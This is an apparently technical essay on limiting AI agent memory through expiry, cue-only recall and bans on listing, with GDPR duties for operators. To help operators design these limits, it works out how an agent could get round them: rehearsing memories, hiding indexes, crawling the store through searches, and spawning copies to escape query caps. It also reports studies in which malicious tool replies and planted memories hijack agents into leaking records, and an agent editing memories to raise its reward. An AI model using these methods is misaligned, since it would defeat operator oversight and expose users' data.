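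A system can overwrite a memory without deleting it. When two memories contradict each other, FadeMem weakens the older one, and Edogun's system marks it as invalid but keeps it in the archive.

The rule also allows a false memory to remove a true one. If somebody falsely tells the assistant that Tom Okafor can eat nuts, the program might delete the record of his allergy. The developer guide *Agent Memory Garbage Collection* (tianpan.co) recommends rejecting updates that contradict core facts and sending them through a separate check.

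### Networks that forget by construction

Unlike a text store that grows forever, a classical Hopfield network loses all its memories at once when it stores more than about 0.138 patterns per neuron. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) calls this the "blackout catastrophe" and explains that the solution is to let new memories gradually overwrite old ones.

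In 1986 the physicist Giorgio Parisi showed that limiting the strength of the connections is enough to do this. Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, gives the rule:

new strength = clip(old strength ± 1/√*N*)

*N* is the number of neurons. Each new pattern moves every connection one step up or down, and "clip" means that a connection already at its upper or lower bound can't move past it.

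To see why this erases old patterns, suppose the upper bound is 3 steps, and two connections stand at 1 and 3 only because an old pattern pushed the first down and the second up. If the next two patterns push both up, the first reaches 3 and the second stays there. The two are now equal, so this pair no longer holds any trace of the old pattern. The same happens across the network as more patterns arrive.

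With a suitable bound, the network can retrieve roughly the last 0.04*N* patterns, however many it has seen. Holding 10,000 patterns would take 250,000 neurons, more than three times as many as an ordinary Hopfield network needs. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports a substantial loss of capacity in other networks of this kind too. A higher bound makes the memory longer but noisier, and Lepre calculates that the longest usable memory comes at a bound of about 0.35, which is 175 steps in each direction for 250,000 neurons.

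Older patterns also need more accurate cues. Lepre cites simulations in which the range of faulty cues that still retrieve a pattern shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age. Memories fade less abruptly in more elaborate designs. *Memory formation in matter* (2018) describes one whose connections have hidden variables that change at different speeds, so its memories decay slowly, following a power law, and it can store about *N*/log *N* of them.

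These networks forget without a nightly deletion job, so forgetting doesn't depend on an operator remembering to run one. But like any classical Hopfield network, they don't keep memories as separate records, so the operator can't exempt a particular memory, such as an allergy, from being forgotten.

### Complete resets

*Intentional Amnesia* (Anderson, 2026) describes the most drastic practice. Anderson runs four agents that look after a software project and clears their context windows every 15 minutes to two hours, depending on the job. The agent that sorts new issues has the shortest cycle, and the one that plans larger changes has one of the longest. After each wipe, the agent starts again by reading a policy file and the current state of the project.

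Anderson began wiping his agents' context because they drifted from his instructions after hours of accumulating it. After eight hours, one agent wrongly concluded that a critical bug was already on record elsewhere. He also finds mistakes easier to trace with the wipes, since only the policy file and the current data could have caused them. He doesn't compare these agents with ones that kept their context, so his account shows that the practice can work for routine jobs but not how much it helps. His agents still have a lasting record in the project's list of issues, which the wipes don't erase.

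Completely resetting a long-term store gives the strongest guarantee of forgetting of any rule, because it removes even the memories that the agent has kept rewriting. The drawback is that it also deletes recent memories. If the operator empties the assistant's store every 100 days, a memory written the day before a reset lasts one day.

Using two stores would soften this. The program could search both but write to only one at a time, switching every 50 days and emptying the store it switches to. Each memory would then last between 50 and 100 days. But the agent could copy material from one store to the other, which a complete reset prevents.

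### Recall that resets the clock

A store can stay at 10,000 memories only if every memory eventually expires. Suppose the program resets a memory's 50-day clock at every recall, and one memory in ten is useful enough to be recalled at least once every 50 days. Those memories never expire, so 20 more build up every day. The store holds 16,300 memories after a year and 45,500 after five.

Developers usually count it as a benefit that recalling a memory extends its life. *Agent Memory Garbage Collection* recommends this because useful memories are renewed through use. For an operator who wants a limit on the agent's past, it is the design's biggest weakness, because the agent can keep a memory indefinitely by rehearsing it. Under the 50-day rule, seven or eight recalls a year are enough. MemoryBank requires recalls less and less often. If the program deleted memories when retention fell to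 0.1, 20 well-timed recalls would keep a memory for a year and a half.

The agent can rehearse a memory without having a list of its memories. If it can write its own queries, it can search for "security audit" every few weeks, and one of the results could be a note reminding it to search again. Rehearsal can also happen by accident. Edogun's system resets the clock on every fact that a search returns, up to 20 at a time, whether or not the answer uses it.

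Test questions can also change what the agent later forgets, because retrieving a fact can refresh it. Edogun and colleagues protected their stores with a read-only wrapper. Without it, their 1,985 test questions would have refreshed many of the facts they retrieved.

The simplest remedy is to count age from the day the program wrote the memory and to ignore recall. Use can still affect a memory's rank or bring its deletion forward, as in the AgentCore guide, which combines three terms:

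score = 0.4*e*^(−*rc*) + 0.35*e*^(−*ra*) + 0.25 × min(*n*/50, 1)

Here *c* is the number of days since the program created the memory, *a* the number since its last use, *n* the number of uses, and *r* a decay rate of 0.027. A memory that scores below 0.3 becomes a candidate for removal. If creation counts as the first use, a memory that is never used again falls below 0.3 after about 34 days, sooner than the 45 days that the guide's setting suggests. A memory with 50 uses, the last one today, scores at least 0.6 whatever its age. Rehearsal could protect such a memory from this rule forever, but the 90-day expiry date applies first, regardless of the score.

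### Summaries that outlive their sources

The same guide then reopens the gap by adding a step called consolidation. Before deleting low-scoring memories, the program sends them to a language model in batches of ten and saves the model's summary of each batch as a new memory. If the office assistant worked this way, the nut allergy from 3 March could be included in a summary on 6 April. That summary would have its own creation date and could be included in another summary on 10 May. The information could therefore last indefinitely, even though no record gets older than 90 days.

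Merging memories is common, and some designs favour the merged copy. In FadeMem, a summary of five memories starts at least as strong as the strongest of them and decays at less than half the base rate, which gives it a half-life of about 37 days instead of 11 in the long-term layer. Zhong and colleagues' chatbot receives an overall summary of events and a portrait of the user along with the memories it recalls, so something from a forgotten conversation can still affect every reply. AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory* describes a setting for how long to keep raw events, up to 365 days, but that setting doesn't cover the long-term memories extracted from them.

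Developers have good reason to merge memories. When Wei and colleagues turned merging off, FadeMem's score on questions that combine several memories fell by more than half, a bigger drop than from removing any other part. An operator can keep the benefit of merging for a while by giving each summary the date of its oldest source. The summary of 6 April would then expire on 22 April along with the allergy note. The operator has to record which memories went into each summary, and summaries of long histories become very short-lived.

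Links between memories need the same treatment. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) builds forgetting into the life cycle of both the nodes and the links in a graph store.

### How long a false memory lasts

An expiry date limits both how long a false memory lasts and how many the store holds at once. If one memory in 100 is false, the assistant writes two false ones a day. If memories expire after 50 days, the store never holds more than about 100 false ones. A permanent store would gain 730 a year.

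An error can outlast the memory that first recorded it if the agent copies it into new memories. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly records which piece of software handles refunds. Every later task that recalls the error may produce new memories based on it. Suppose a false memory leads to one new false memory every 40 days on average. If each lasts 50 days, it produces an average of 1.25 successors before it expires, and the error spreads. Shortening the lifetime to 30 days reduces that average to 0.75, and the error dies out after about four records in all. If copies inherit the date of the original, they are all gone by day 50 even with the longer lifetime.

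*Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default* (2026) suggests giving most new memories a short lease, of minutes to hours for details of the current task, and promoting only some of them to longer storage. The main worry is that an agent may save hidden instructions from a web page or a support ticket, which turns a one-off attack into a recurring one. The scheme's value depends on how memories qualify for promotion. A check by a person or a separate program could catch a false memory, but if frequent use is enough, promotion is just another form of rehearsal. FadeMem, for example, moved 23% of low-importance memories into its long-term layer because the agent had used them often.

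### What must not fade

Some information has to outlast any timer. Safety instructions are the easiest case because they don't belong in the store. Anderson's agents read theirs from a policy file at the start of every cycle, so his wipes can't remove them.

Consent needs more care, because forgetting a refusal can do more harm than forgetting a permission. If the assistant forgets that Priya allowed it to give her phone number to caterers, it has to ask again, which is a small nuisance, but if it forgets that she said no, it may share the number. Permissions can therefore expire, but refusals and withdrawals should stay. Otherwise, if Priya gave permission in March and withdrew it in April, a rule that extends a memory's life each time it is recalled could keep the permission and delete the withdrawal.

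An allergy is the standard example of a fact that is rarely useful but dangerous to lose. To keep such facts, Edogun and colleagues set the decay rate of core facts about the user to zero, which they describe as a policy decision, not something they measured. The difficulty is deciding who can make a fact permanent. An agent that can do this to its own memories can avoid the expiry date, and so can an attacker who presents a planted memory as a safety warning.

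It would be safer for the operator to keep these facts in a separate, permanent store that the agent can't write to. The agent could propose an entry, and a person would approve it. The program would still search this store by cue, so the allergy would come up when someone ordered lunch and rarely otherwise. In an office, the client's contact record may be the natural place for such a fact.

The exemptions also have to be rare. If the operator approved one memory in 20, the permanent store would gain ten memories a day and would be larger than the fading one in less than three years. Each exempt memory could have a review date, when a person either confirms it with Tom Okafor or removes it.

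## Preventing the agent from listing its store

Many products let an agent list its memories, and Anthropic instructs its model to look at the list before starting work. Banning listing would therefore remove a feature that agents already use.

### What current products allow

Anthropic's memory tool for developers, for example, has a "view" command. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, its interface automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else. The directory gives each file's size and name, such as "refund_policies".

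Listing is even harder to separate from the agent's other work in Anthropic's service for hosting agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that appear to the agent as ordinary folders, which it reads with the same tools it uses for any other files, so the developer has no separate memory command to switch off. Each store holds up to 2,000 memories and a session can use up to eight stores, so the example store's memories would fit into five.

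Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Claude in September 2025 to describe its tools, and two of them searched past chats. One required a query. The other returned recent chats in date order and accepted "before" and "after" dates, so Claude could have listed a user's whole history by repeatedly asking for chats older than the last one it had seen. The first tool allowed recall only by cue, but this didn't prevent listing because Claude could use the second tool instead.

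At the time, OpenAI's software instead put details of earlier conversations into ChatGPT's context window at the start of each chat, so the model could repeat them without a list command. In March 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic's feature for importing memories from another assistant is just a prompt. The user gives it to the old assistant, which is supposed to list every memory it has and then confirm that the list is complete. An agent under the three limits could not produce such a list or confirm that it was complete.

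Search-only tools, such as the one for Letta's archive, come closest to a ban on listing. *BetaMem* (2026) is a research design for agents that act in the physical world. Its read call takes a question or the name of a person or thing, plus a limit on how much to read.

### Why developers let agents list

In its description of the memory tool, Anthropic tells Claude to keep the directory organised. For agents that still make a mess, it suggests a prompt about renaming or deleting old files and creating new ones only when necessary. An agent that can't see what it already has will struggle to follow that advice. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* claims that Anthropic's latest models save fuller, better organised memories and choose more carefully what to remember when they use a file system. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because these models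 have had a lot of practice with files.

Listing also helps an agent pick up unfinished work. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends a progress log and a checklist of features, which the agent reads at the start of every session.

A program can do most of this without showing the agent a list, by merging duplicates when it saves memories and loading one progress note at the start of a session. But it shouldn't tell the agent about the duplicates. If saving "Tom Okafor cannot eat nuts" returned "already stored", the agent could test any guess about the store by trying to save it. A list also lets the agent see that something is missing, and the program can't easily replace that.

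A complete list can also be too long to use. *MemAudit* (2026) tested how well a model could infer facts about users from various agents' memories, given either the whole store or the five best search results. With one system, Mem-T, the median store held 458 items, and for some users the whole store overflowed the model's context window. The model answered "unknown" for those users, and the average score fell to 0.130, even though the same model could find evidence in five search results. Several other systems' stores fit in the window, so this problem is limited to large stores.

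### Removing the list command and its substitutes

The developer's first step is to remove any command that lists or counts memories. With Anthropic's memory tool, the developer's own program carries out each command and decides what text to return, so it could refuse to show the directory. But the error messages Anthropic recommends would still reveal information. If the agent tries to create a file that already exists, the program tells it so, which lets the agent test guesses at file names. If the agent tries to replace a phrase that occurs several times in a file, the program returns the line numbers. Claude would also still receive the automatic instruction to view the directory, even though it couldn't. A new tool that only searches would probably be easier to get right than a file tool with parts removed.

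The ban on listing also has to cover the agent's other tools. If the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the database, it can read the database file, a backup or a log of past searches.

Identifiers can also reveal information about the store. If the program numbers memories in order and lets the agent fetch one by its number, the agent can list the store by counting. Even without a fetch command, the agent can use the highest number it has seen to estimate roughly how many memories the program has ever written. Random identifiers solve both problems. Removing identifiers altogether would make it hard for the agent to report that a particular memory is wrong, but the program could give each search result a label that expires when the session ends.

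Dates are harder to hide because the agent needs them. A memory such as "the lifts will be out next Thursday" is useless without the date it was written. The program can show each result's date, or a rough age such as "about five weeks", without allowing searches by date.

An agent that writes its own memories can keep an index of their titles and save it as a memory. Anthropic allows about 25,000 tokens per memory. If a title takes five tokens, two memories of that size could index all 10,000 memories in the example store, and one search for "index" might return both. If the program limits every memory to 50 tokens, the same index fills 1,000 memories and takes at least 200 searches to read. Having a separate program write the memories would also help, since the agent might then not know exactly what it has stored.

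### Limiting what each search returns

The agent can list the store by searching repeatedly, so the developer also has to limit the searches. An agent can get around a cap on the number of results per query by rephrasing the query, or by paging through the results if the search has page numbers, as Letta's does. *Digging Deeper into Deep Web Databases by Breaking Through the Top-k Barrier* (2012) treats this as a formal problem for websites that show only the best k matches. The aim is to find the next-best match, and then the one after that, by sending further queries without knowing how the site ranks its records. The office assistant could do something similar by searching for "security audit", then "security audit in March", then "e-mail about the security audit".

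A minimum similarity score wastes many of an agent's exploratory searches, since a vague query may return nothing. But if a search can return five memories and returns only three, the agent learns that no other memory passes the minimum for that cue. Without a minimum, every search returns five memories and the agent can't tell when it has exhausted a subject. The minimum still seems worth having because it keeps irrelevant memories out of the results.

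A daily limit on queries has to cover all sessions and copies of the agent together, or the agent could get around it by starting more copies. The limit should apply to queries that the agent types, not to searches that the program runs automatically. Otherwise the assistant might use up its allowance by noon and order Tom Okafor's lunch without seeing the note about nuts. But the agent also has some influence over the automatic searches. If the program searches once for each step of a plan, an agent that writes a 100-step plan gets 100 searches. An operator should therefore count both kinds.

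Splitting the store by task puts most of it out of the agent's reach during a session. Anthropic suggests separate stores for each user, team or project, and a developer can attach them only when a session starts. OpenAI added a similar option to ChatGPT in August 2025, with memory that stays within one project. If the operator divided the example store into ten equal parts and gave each session one of them, the agent could not reach the other 9,000 memories in that session, however many searches it ran. But it could list its own part much more easily, because that part would hold only 1,000 memories.

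The split also makes recall worse when a task needs a memory from another store. For example, the nut allergy might be in the catering store when the assistant is booking a flight with a meal. Anthropic's version also gives the agent a short description of each attached store, and an operator would want to keep these descriptions vague.

### How many searches reveal the whole store

Suppose the agent can only search, and each search returns five of the 10,000 memories. If the agent chooses its searches so that no memory comes up twice, it needs 10,000/5 = 2,000 searches to see them all.

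If each search instead returns five memories at random, the expected share that the agent has not seen after *s* searches is

unseen = (1 − 5/10,000)^*s*

This falls to a half after about 1,390 searches. The second half takes much longer, because more and more of the results are repeats. When only one memory is left, each search has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. The expected number of searches to see everything is about

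(10,000/5) × (ln 10,000 + 0.577) ≈ 19,600

Those searches would return 98,000 results, or 4.9 million tokens, nearly five times the largest context window that Anthropic describes. The agent would have to keep notes on what it had found, and any notes it kept in the store would be derived copies.

The store also changes while the agent searches. At 20 searches a day, even the perfect 2,000 searches would take 100 days. By then, every memory from the first day would have been gone for seven weeks. During the 50 days that a memory lasts, the agent makes 1,000 searches and receives 5,000 results. A given memory comes up 0.5 times on average, so the chance that the agent ever sees it is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 39%.

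The general formula is simpler than it looks at first:

share ever seen = 1 − *e*^(−*kq*/*w*)

Here *k* is the number of results per search, *q* the number of searches a day and *w* the number of memories written a day. The lifetime of a memory cancels out because a shorter lifetime gives each memory less time to come up in a search but also shrinks the store, so each search draws on fewer memories. Reducing the number of results or searches therefore lowers the share of its memories that an agent sees, but making memories expire faster doesn't.

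The table uses five results per search and 200 new memories a day.

| Searches a day | Share ever seen if results are random | Share ever seen with perfect aim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 39% | 50% |
| 40 | 63% | 100% |
| 100 | 92% | 100% |

If searches return fewer memories a day than the program writes, the agent can never see the whole store, even if no search returns a memory it has already seen. But a fixed number of searches may be too many in a quiet office. If the program writes only 20 memories a day and the agent still makes 20 searches, random results would show it more than 99% of them. The operator should therefore set the daily search allowance as a fraction of the number of new memories, not as a fixed number.

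Many real stores are also far smaller than 10,000 items. In *MemAudit*, the median store for Mem0 held 190. With five random results per search, an agent would have seen half the store after 26 searches and probably all of it after about 220, which is 11 days at 20 searches a day. A ban on listing does little to keep an agent from seeing all of a store that small unless the operator allows only a few searches.

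Actual searches aren't random. An assistant that orders lunch every day will keep seeing the same few catering memories and may never see the note about the roof, so ordinary work probably reveals much less than 39%. An agent trying to list its store can do better than chance by searching for subjects it hasn't seen yet.

### Crawling a database through its search form

Computer scientists studied a similar problem before language models existed, because search engines wanted to copy databases that websites show only through a search form. *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) assumes a form with filters, such as a price range. The site returns at most k matching records and shows whether there are more. Repeating the same search may return the same k records, so the crawler has to change its filters.

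The basic method is to search a range and, if it holds more than k records, split it in two and search each part. The crawler has every record once each part holds at most k. Cutting each range in the middle wastes searches when the records are unevenly spread. Sheng and colleagues instead use the records each search returns to choose a cut that leaves at least k/4 records on each side where possible. With a fixed number of numerical filters, the number of searches is then at most a constant multiple of n/k, where n is the number of records. They proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Crawling can take far more searches when the filters pick from a list of categories.

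In practice, it took only about 200 searches to copy 69,768 records from Yahoo! Autos, a site for buying and selling cars that returned up to 1,000 records per search. The theoretical minimum was 70 searches. In one set of tests, the number of searches halved each time the limit on records per search doubled. Records came in at a steady rate, so a crawler that stopped halfway had about half the database.

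These results are old, but the mathematics still applies to any agent that can filter its memories by date. Suppose that the agent can search any period, and that each search returns up to five memories and indicates whether there are more. If 10,000 memories are evenly spread over 50 days, the agent can keep splitting every period in half, and after 11 rounds each period holds four or five memories. That takes 4,095 searches, compared with about 19,600 if the results were random, and the agent can tell when it has finished. If the search returns the newest five memories before a given date, as Claude's chat-history tool more or less did with chats, 2,000 searches are enough. *BetaMem*'s read call also accepts limits on time and place. A designer who wants to prevent listing should remove the agent's date filters before trying subtler measures.

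A plain similarity search has no such filters, and without a minimum score it never signals that a subject is exhausted, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. But one of the impossibility results still applies. Sheng and colleagues point out that if more than k records are identical, nobody can be sure of extracting the whole database, because the site can always leave out the same one. Their method therefore had no solution for the Yahoo! data at k = 64. Likewise, if 30 sandwich orders have the same embedding and a search returns 5 memories, 25 of the orders might never come up, but these are the memories that least need hiding.

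### What extraction experiments found

Security researchers have measured how much of an agent's memory an outsider can extract through repeated requests. An agent trying to list its own store would have to use the same top-k search as these outsiders.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and another that shops online. Both ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Each agent's store held 200 past requests and the agent's solutions to them. The attacker could only send requests, and used 30 with varied wording to try to make the agent reveal the stored records that its search had returned.

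| Agent | Results per search | Distinct records expected from random results | Distinct records actually returned | Records the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 4 | 91 | 55 | 50 |
| Online shopping | 3 | 73 | 27 | 26 |

An agent that lists its own store can read everything a search returns, so the number of different records returned matters most. In both cases this number was well below what random results would have given, so the searches kept finding the same records.

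The attack was partly responsible for the repetition. Every request had to tell the agent to reveal its records, and this shared wording made the requests similar. When the researchers added a different shopping term to each of 50 requests, the shopping agent returned 84 distinct records, up from 35. Random results would have given 106. An agent searching on its own behalf doesn't need the shared wording, so the random model may be a fair guide to what it could retrieve with varied queries.

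The memory's settings also affected how many records leaked. Returning more results per search consistently exposed more records. The health agent originally compared texts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and leaked 50 records. With cosine similarity, it leaked 20 to 27, depending on the embedding model. Larger stores generally leaked more records but a smaller share of the total. The shopping agent leaked 18 records out of 50 and 34 out of 500. The researchers treat the higher count as a higher risk, which makes sense for privacy, but the falling share is the better measure for preventing a complete list.

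Both agents kept all users' records in one store. The researchers suggested separating the records by user or session but didn't test this. Many products now do it, but *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a tool the agent uses, such as a weather service, can still extract memories. In the agents studied, the program automatically searches the store with the text of each tool's reply. The attacker can therefore choose the cue by writing the reply, and a hijacked agent can send the recalled memories back to the tool.

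Cues from the program are therefore safer than cues from the agent only if nobody hostile can write the text that the program uses as a cue. An agent might also be able to steer its own recall by opening certain files or web pages.

Gao and colleagues mainly tested a GPT-5-mini agent with 200 medical records and three results per search. When users called the malicious tool often, over 200 requests, the attack extracted 80% of the records. Three earlier methods, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 3 to 30%. With only 20 requests that called the tool, the new attack extracted 47%, because it continued while the user asked about other things in the same session.

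Its advantage came partly from planning the searches. The attacker keeps track of what it has found and picks cues that should reach other parts of the store. In one comparison, searching only near known records stalled at about 80 of the 200 records, searching only in new areas reached about 100, and switching between the two reached about 180. So a determined searcher can find nearly everything in a small store, even without knowing any of the contents at the start. An agent with a tool for running code could presumably plan its searches the same way.

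### How well the defences worked

Returning fewer results per search helped in Gao's experiments, but not enough. The attack obtained 90.5% of the records with six results per search and still obtained about 60% with two. A memory system that filters its search results and summarises what it stores lowered the share obtained from 80% to 55%. Keeping the embedding model secret would have made almost no difference, because the attack worked about equally well when the attacker's embedding model differed from the agent's.

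Common agent software also limits the number of tool calls per request, typically to between 5 and 20. Gao and colleagues got around this by leaving instructions that restarted the attack later. In one version, they stored the instructions as a long-term memory. After a single use of the malicious tool, 200 everyday requests in new sessions extracted 77.5% of the store from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planted memory never expired in these tests. A 50-day expiry would have forced the attacker to renew it, but at 20 requests a day, 200 requests take only ten days.

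Returning fewer results also reduces useful recall. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured both recall and leakage in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They planted random codes in users' past messages and then tried to get the agent to repeat them. As the number of results rose from one to six, the share of ordinary questions that the agent answered correctly rose from 46% to 66%, while the share of codes it gave away rose from 47% to about 90%. Each store held no more than six sessions, so six results covered practically everything. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how hard it would be to find one secret among 10,000 memories.

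Storing a few key facts in place of the raw messages worked better, cutting extraction by about 60% while lowering useful recall by only about five percentage points. Returning more results then no longer leaked more codes, because most of the codes weren't in the store. But a random code is the kind of detail a summary of key facts would leave out. The summary would keep Tom Okafor's allergy because it is useful, as are most of the memories an operator might not want the agent to list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real deletion requests concern meaningful facts, which their codes don't represent.

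The defences in these studies are hard to rank because the stores, models and attackers all differ. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets up a common test for systems that look things up in a collection of documents. The attacker sends queries over many rounds, and researchers can vary the attack, defence, documents and models separately. A similar test for agent memory would ideally include a daily limit on searches and an expiry date, neither of which the extraction studies above tested.

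Hiding the list slows an agent down but doesn't prevent it from building one. The delay helps most in a large store with a strict daily limit, because the agent would need weeks of searches unrelated to its work, and an operator who reads the search log would have a good chance of noticing them. When the agent knows what it is looking for, the delay helps least. If the store holds twelve memories about security audits, an agent could find them all in as few as three searches that would look like ordinary work.

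## Keeping the full store open to users and auditors

Suppose Tom Okafor asks the company what its office assistant has recorded about him, and wants it all deleted. If nobody could list the store, the company would have to search with guesses such as "Okafor" or "nuts", and would never know whether it had found everything. It couldn't correct a mistake that no search brought up. An auditor looking for planted memories would have the same problem.

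The usual solution is to apply the limits only to the agent. The operator and users can read, correct and delete memories, while the agent can only recall them.

### Separate access for people and the agent

People can read the store through a separate console with its own login, which the agent must not have.

People can still give the agent the list by accident. If the company exports everything about Okafor and e-mails it to Priya for checking, an agent that can search company mail can read the export. Exports and audit reports should stay in a system that the agent can't open.

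Users shouldn't all see the whole store, because it holds memories about many people. Priya, for example, has no need to read what the assistant recorded about a colleague's sick leave. A few auditors could have access to everything, and each user could see the memories about themselves. The program would then have to know whom each memory concerns. A search for Okafor's name would miss "Thursday's visitor needs step-free access", even though Okafor is the visitor. The program could instead tag each memory with the people it concerns and hide the tags from the agent. Without tags, somebody would have to read all 10,000 memories, which would take about 14 hours at five seconds each.

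Users may not review an agent's memories even when they can. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, warn that doing so could become a new administrative chore. They think that if an agent asked after every prompt what it may keep, many people would give up and share everything, as they do with website cookies. An operator shouldn't rely on users to find bad memories. One auditor, spending five seconds on each, could read a day's 200 new memories in about 17 minutes.

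### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes four principles for safe episodic memory. The table compares them with the three limits, on the assumption that the limits on recall and listing apply only to the agent.

| Principle | Cue-only recall | Rolling loss | Ban on listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can interpret the memories | No effect | Strains it: old memories are gone | No effect |
| Users can add and delete memories | Supports it: an added warning comes up when relevant | Strains it: added memories expire | Supports it: the agent is less likely to notice a deletion |
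| Memories are detachable from the rest of the system | No effect | Depends on it | No effect |
| The agent can't edit memories | No effect | Compatible if only age counts | Supports it: the agent has trouble finding memories to change |

DeChant distinguishes memories that people can read directly, such as a text store or video, from compressed ones that a system must turn into accurate summaries or answers. He also wants users to be able to ask whether an agent has ever done something, or what was different this time. A search that returns five results can't reliably answer the first question, because one missed record could make the answer wrong. Full access to the store solves that problem, but under rolling loss the answer covers only the last 50 days.

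Users could also add memories of things that never happened to the agent. DeChant suggests adding examples of bad actions, so that an agent recognises when it is starting to do something similar. Cue-only recall suits this well because the start of a similar action is a good cue. The operator would have to renew these examples before they expired, or keep them in the separate permanent store for facts that must not fade.

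The third principle calls for a format that lets users remove memories cleanly. Human memories could not be removed this way, since the parts of one episode probably lie in several brain regions. DeChant accepts that a detachable memory might be less capable than a human one.

He proposes the fourth principle because an agent might cheat. If its reward depends on a performance report drawn from its memory, it could raise the reward by changing the memory instead of doing better work. He would therefore forbid an agent to add, delete or change memories, except for the editing involved in creating them. Many of today's products are less strict and let agents write and reorganise their own notes. An expiry date satisfies the principle because the operator's program does the deleting. But if recall extends a memory's life or new information overwrites old, the agent gains some influence over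 which memories survive, so an operator following the principle strictly would have to give up both features.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them intact. The ban on editing is meant to keep the record accurate, but users can also make it inaccurate. An employee who used the assistant to split a large bill could delete the memory afterwards. Frazier and Joseph think changing one's listed hometown may be harmless, but entering a false weight could affect medical advice once agents deal with doctors. The console could record who changed or deleted a memory, and when, without keeping the old text. An auditor would then see that the employee had deleted six memories the day before an investigation, but not what they contained.

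### Records for monitoring and explanation

DeChant expects good memory records to do more than ordinary activity logs. A system could learn to summarise only the actions that might be dangerous, which would help an operator with hundreds of agents and too few auditors. A government or company could also inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody had used civilian technology for military purposes, perhaps as part of export controls.

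To explain an action, he wants a record of what the agent perceived and how that interacted with internal states such as its goals. A text store usually has no direct record of internal states, and it doesn't show which memories the agent had recalled when it acted. Under cue-only recall, those memories can change from one request to the next.

The operator can fill the second gap by logging what each search returned. Suppose the assistant books the usual caterer again and the food comes late. The log would show whether the memory of the earlier delay had expired, whether the search had missed it, or whether the assistant had received it and ignored it. These failures need different fixes, and the assistant couldn't reliably report which one had happened.

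If the log contains only identifiers, it becomes useless once the memories expire, but if it contains the text of the memories, it keeps a copy of them past their expiry date. The operator has to choose how long to keep the log and be able to justify that choice, partly because data protection law applies to the log too.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people rights over information about them. The UK has its own version. Most of the duties below fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the office assistant, the controller is the company.

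Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed* explains that the GDPR sets no specific periods for different types of data, so a 50-day expiry date doesn't guarantee compliance. If the assistant noted Okafor's arrival time for a single visit, the company may have no reason to keep it for another seven weeks, but his allergy could matter for as long as he is a client. Article 5 also requires the company to demonstrate that it follows the article's principles, which would be difficult if it couldn't list what the store contains.

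Article 15 of the GDPR lets Okafor ask whether the company is processing data about him and, if so, obtain a copy. The company must also tell him its purposes, the categories of data, who has received or will receive the data, and any available information about the source if he didn't supply it. It must say how long it plans to keep the data or, if that isn't possible, what criteria it uses to decide. If memories have a fixed expiry date, the period is 50 days. If recall extends a memory's life, the company can only explain the rule. The copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, so the company may have to leave out some details about Priya.

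Rolling deletion could remove memories while the company is preparing its reply. To avoid this, the company could copy the relevant memories on the day the request arrives and keep the copies where the agent can't reach them.

Article 17 of the GDPR requires the company to erase personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or held it only because of a consent that the person has since withdrawn. Exceptions include data the company needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. The company might therefore have to keep a record of who approved an invoice but erase the same person's lunch preferences.

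Under Article 18, if Okafor says a memory is wrong, he can have the company restrict its use while it checks. The company may keep storing the memory, but with a few exceptions it needs his consent to do anything else with it. Lowering the memory's search rank wouldn't be enough, but separate access makes it easy for the program to exclude the memory from the agent's searches and leave it visible in the console.

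These articles place the duties on the company and don't require the agent itself to produce a list. A ban on listing is compatible with them if it applies only to the agent.

The rules may change, because in October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed its position on simplifying data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says that an organisation could treat an access request as excessive if it could show "an abusive intention", such as repeated requests meant only to cause harm. A single request like Okafor's wouldn't fit that description. The proposal isn't law yet, and negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

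### Deleting every copy

To erase the record of Okafor's nut allergy, the company has to delete both the original text of 3 March and its embedding. If the program blanks the text but keeps the embedding, a search for "nuts" will still match the empty record and reveal what it was about.

The next step covers derived copies, such as summaries, keywords, graph links and the note about a nut-free menu. Chen and colleagues tested this step in their study that planted random codes in users' messages. After deleting a code in various ways, they tried again to make the agent reveal it. The table shows the results for 50 test cases in which the program also kept summaries of key facts.

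| What the program deleted | Code still recoverable, Gemma 3 12B | Code still recoverable, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the raw text only | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the raw text, followed by new summaries of the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| The code in every copy, along with any records this left empty | 0% | 0% |
| The code in every copy, with a redaction marker in its place | 0% | 0% |

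Deleting only the raw text made no real difference. The code remained recoverable in only about 20% of cases because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes, so the share could be much higher for a useful fact such as an allergy. The three successful methods also had an easy task, since a program can find a fixed string like a code. Chen and colleagues checked only for exact repetitions, not for traces in embeddings or caches.

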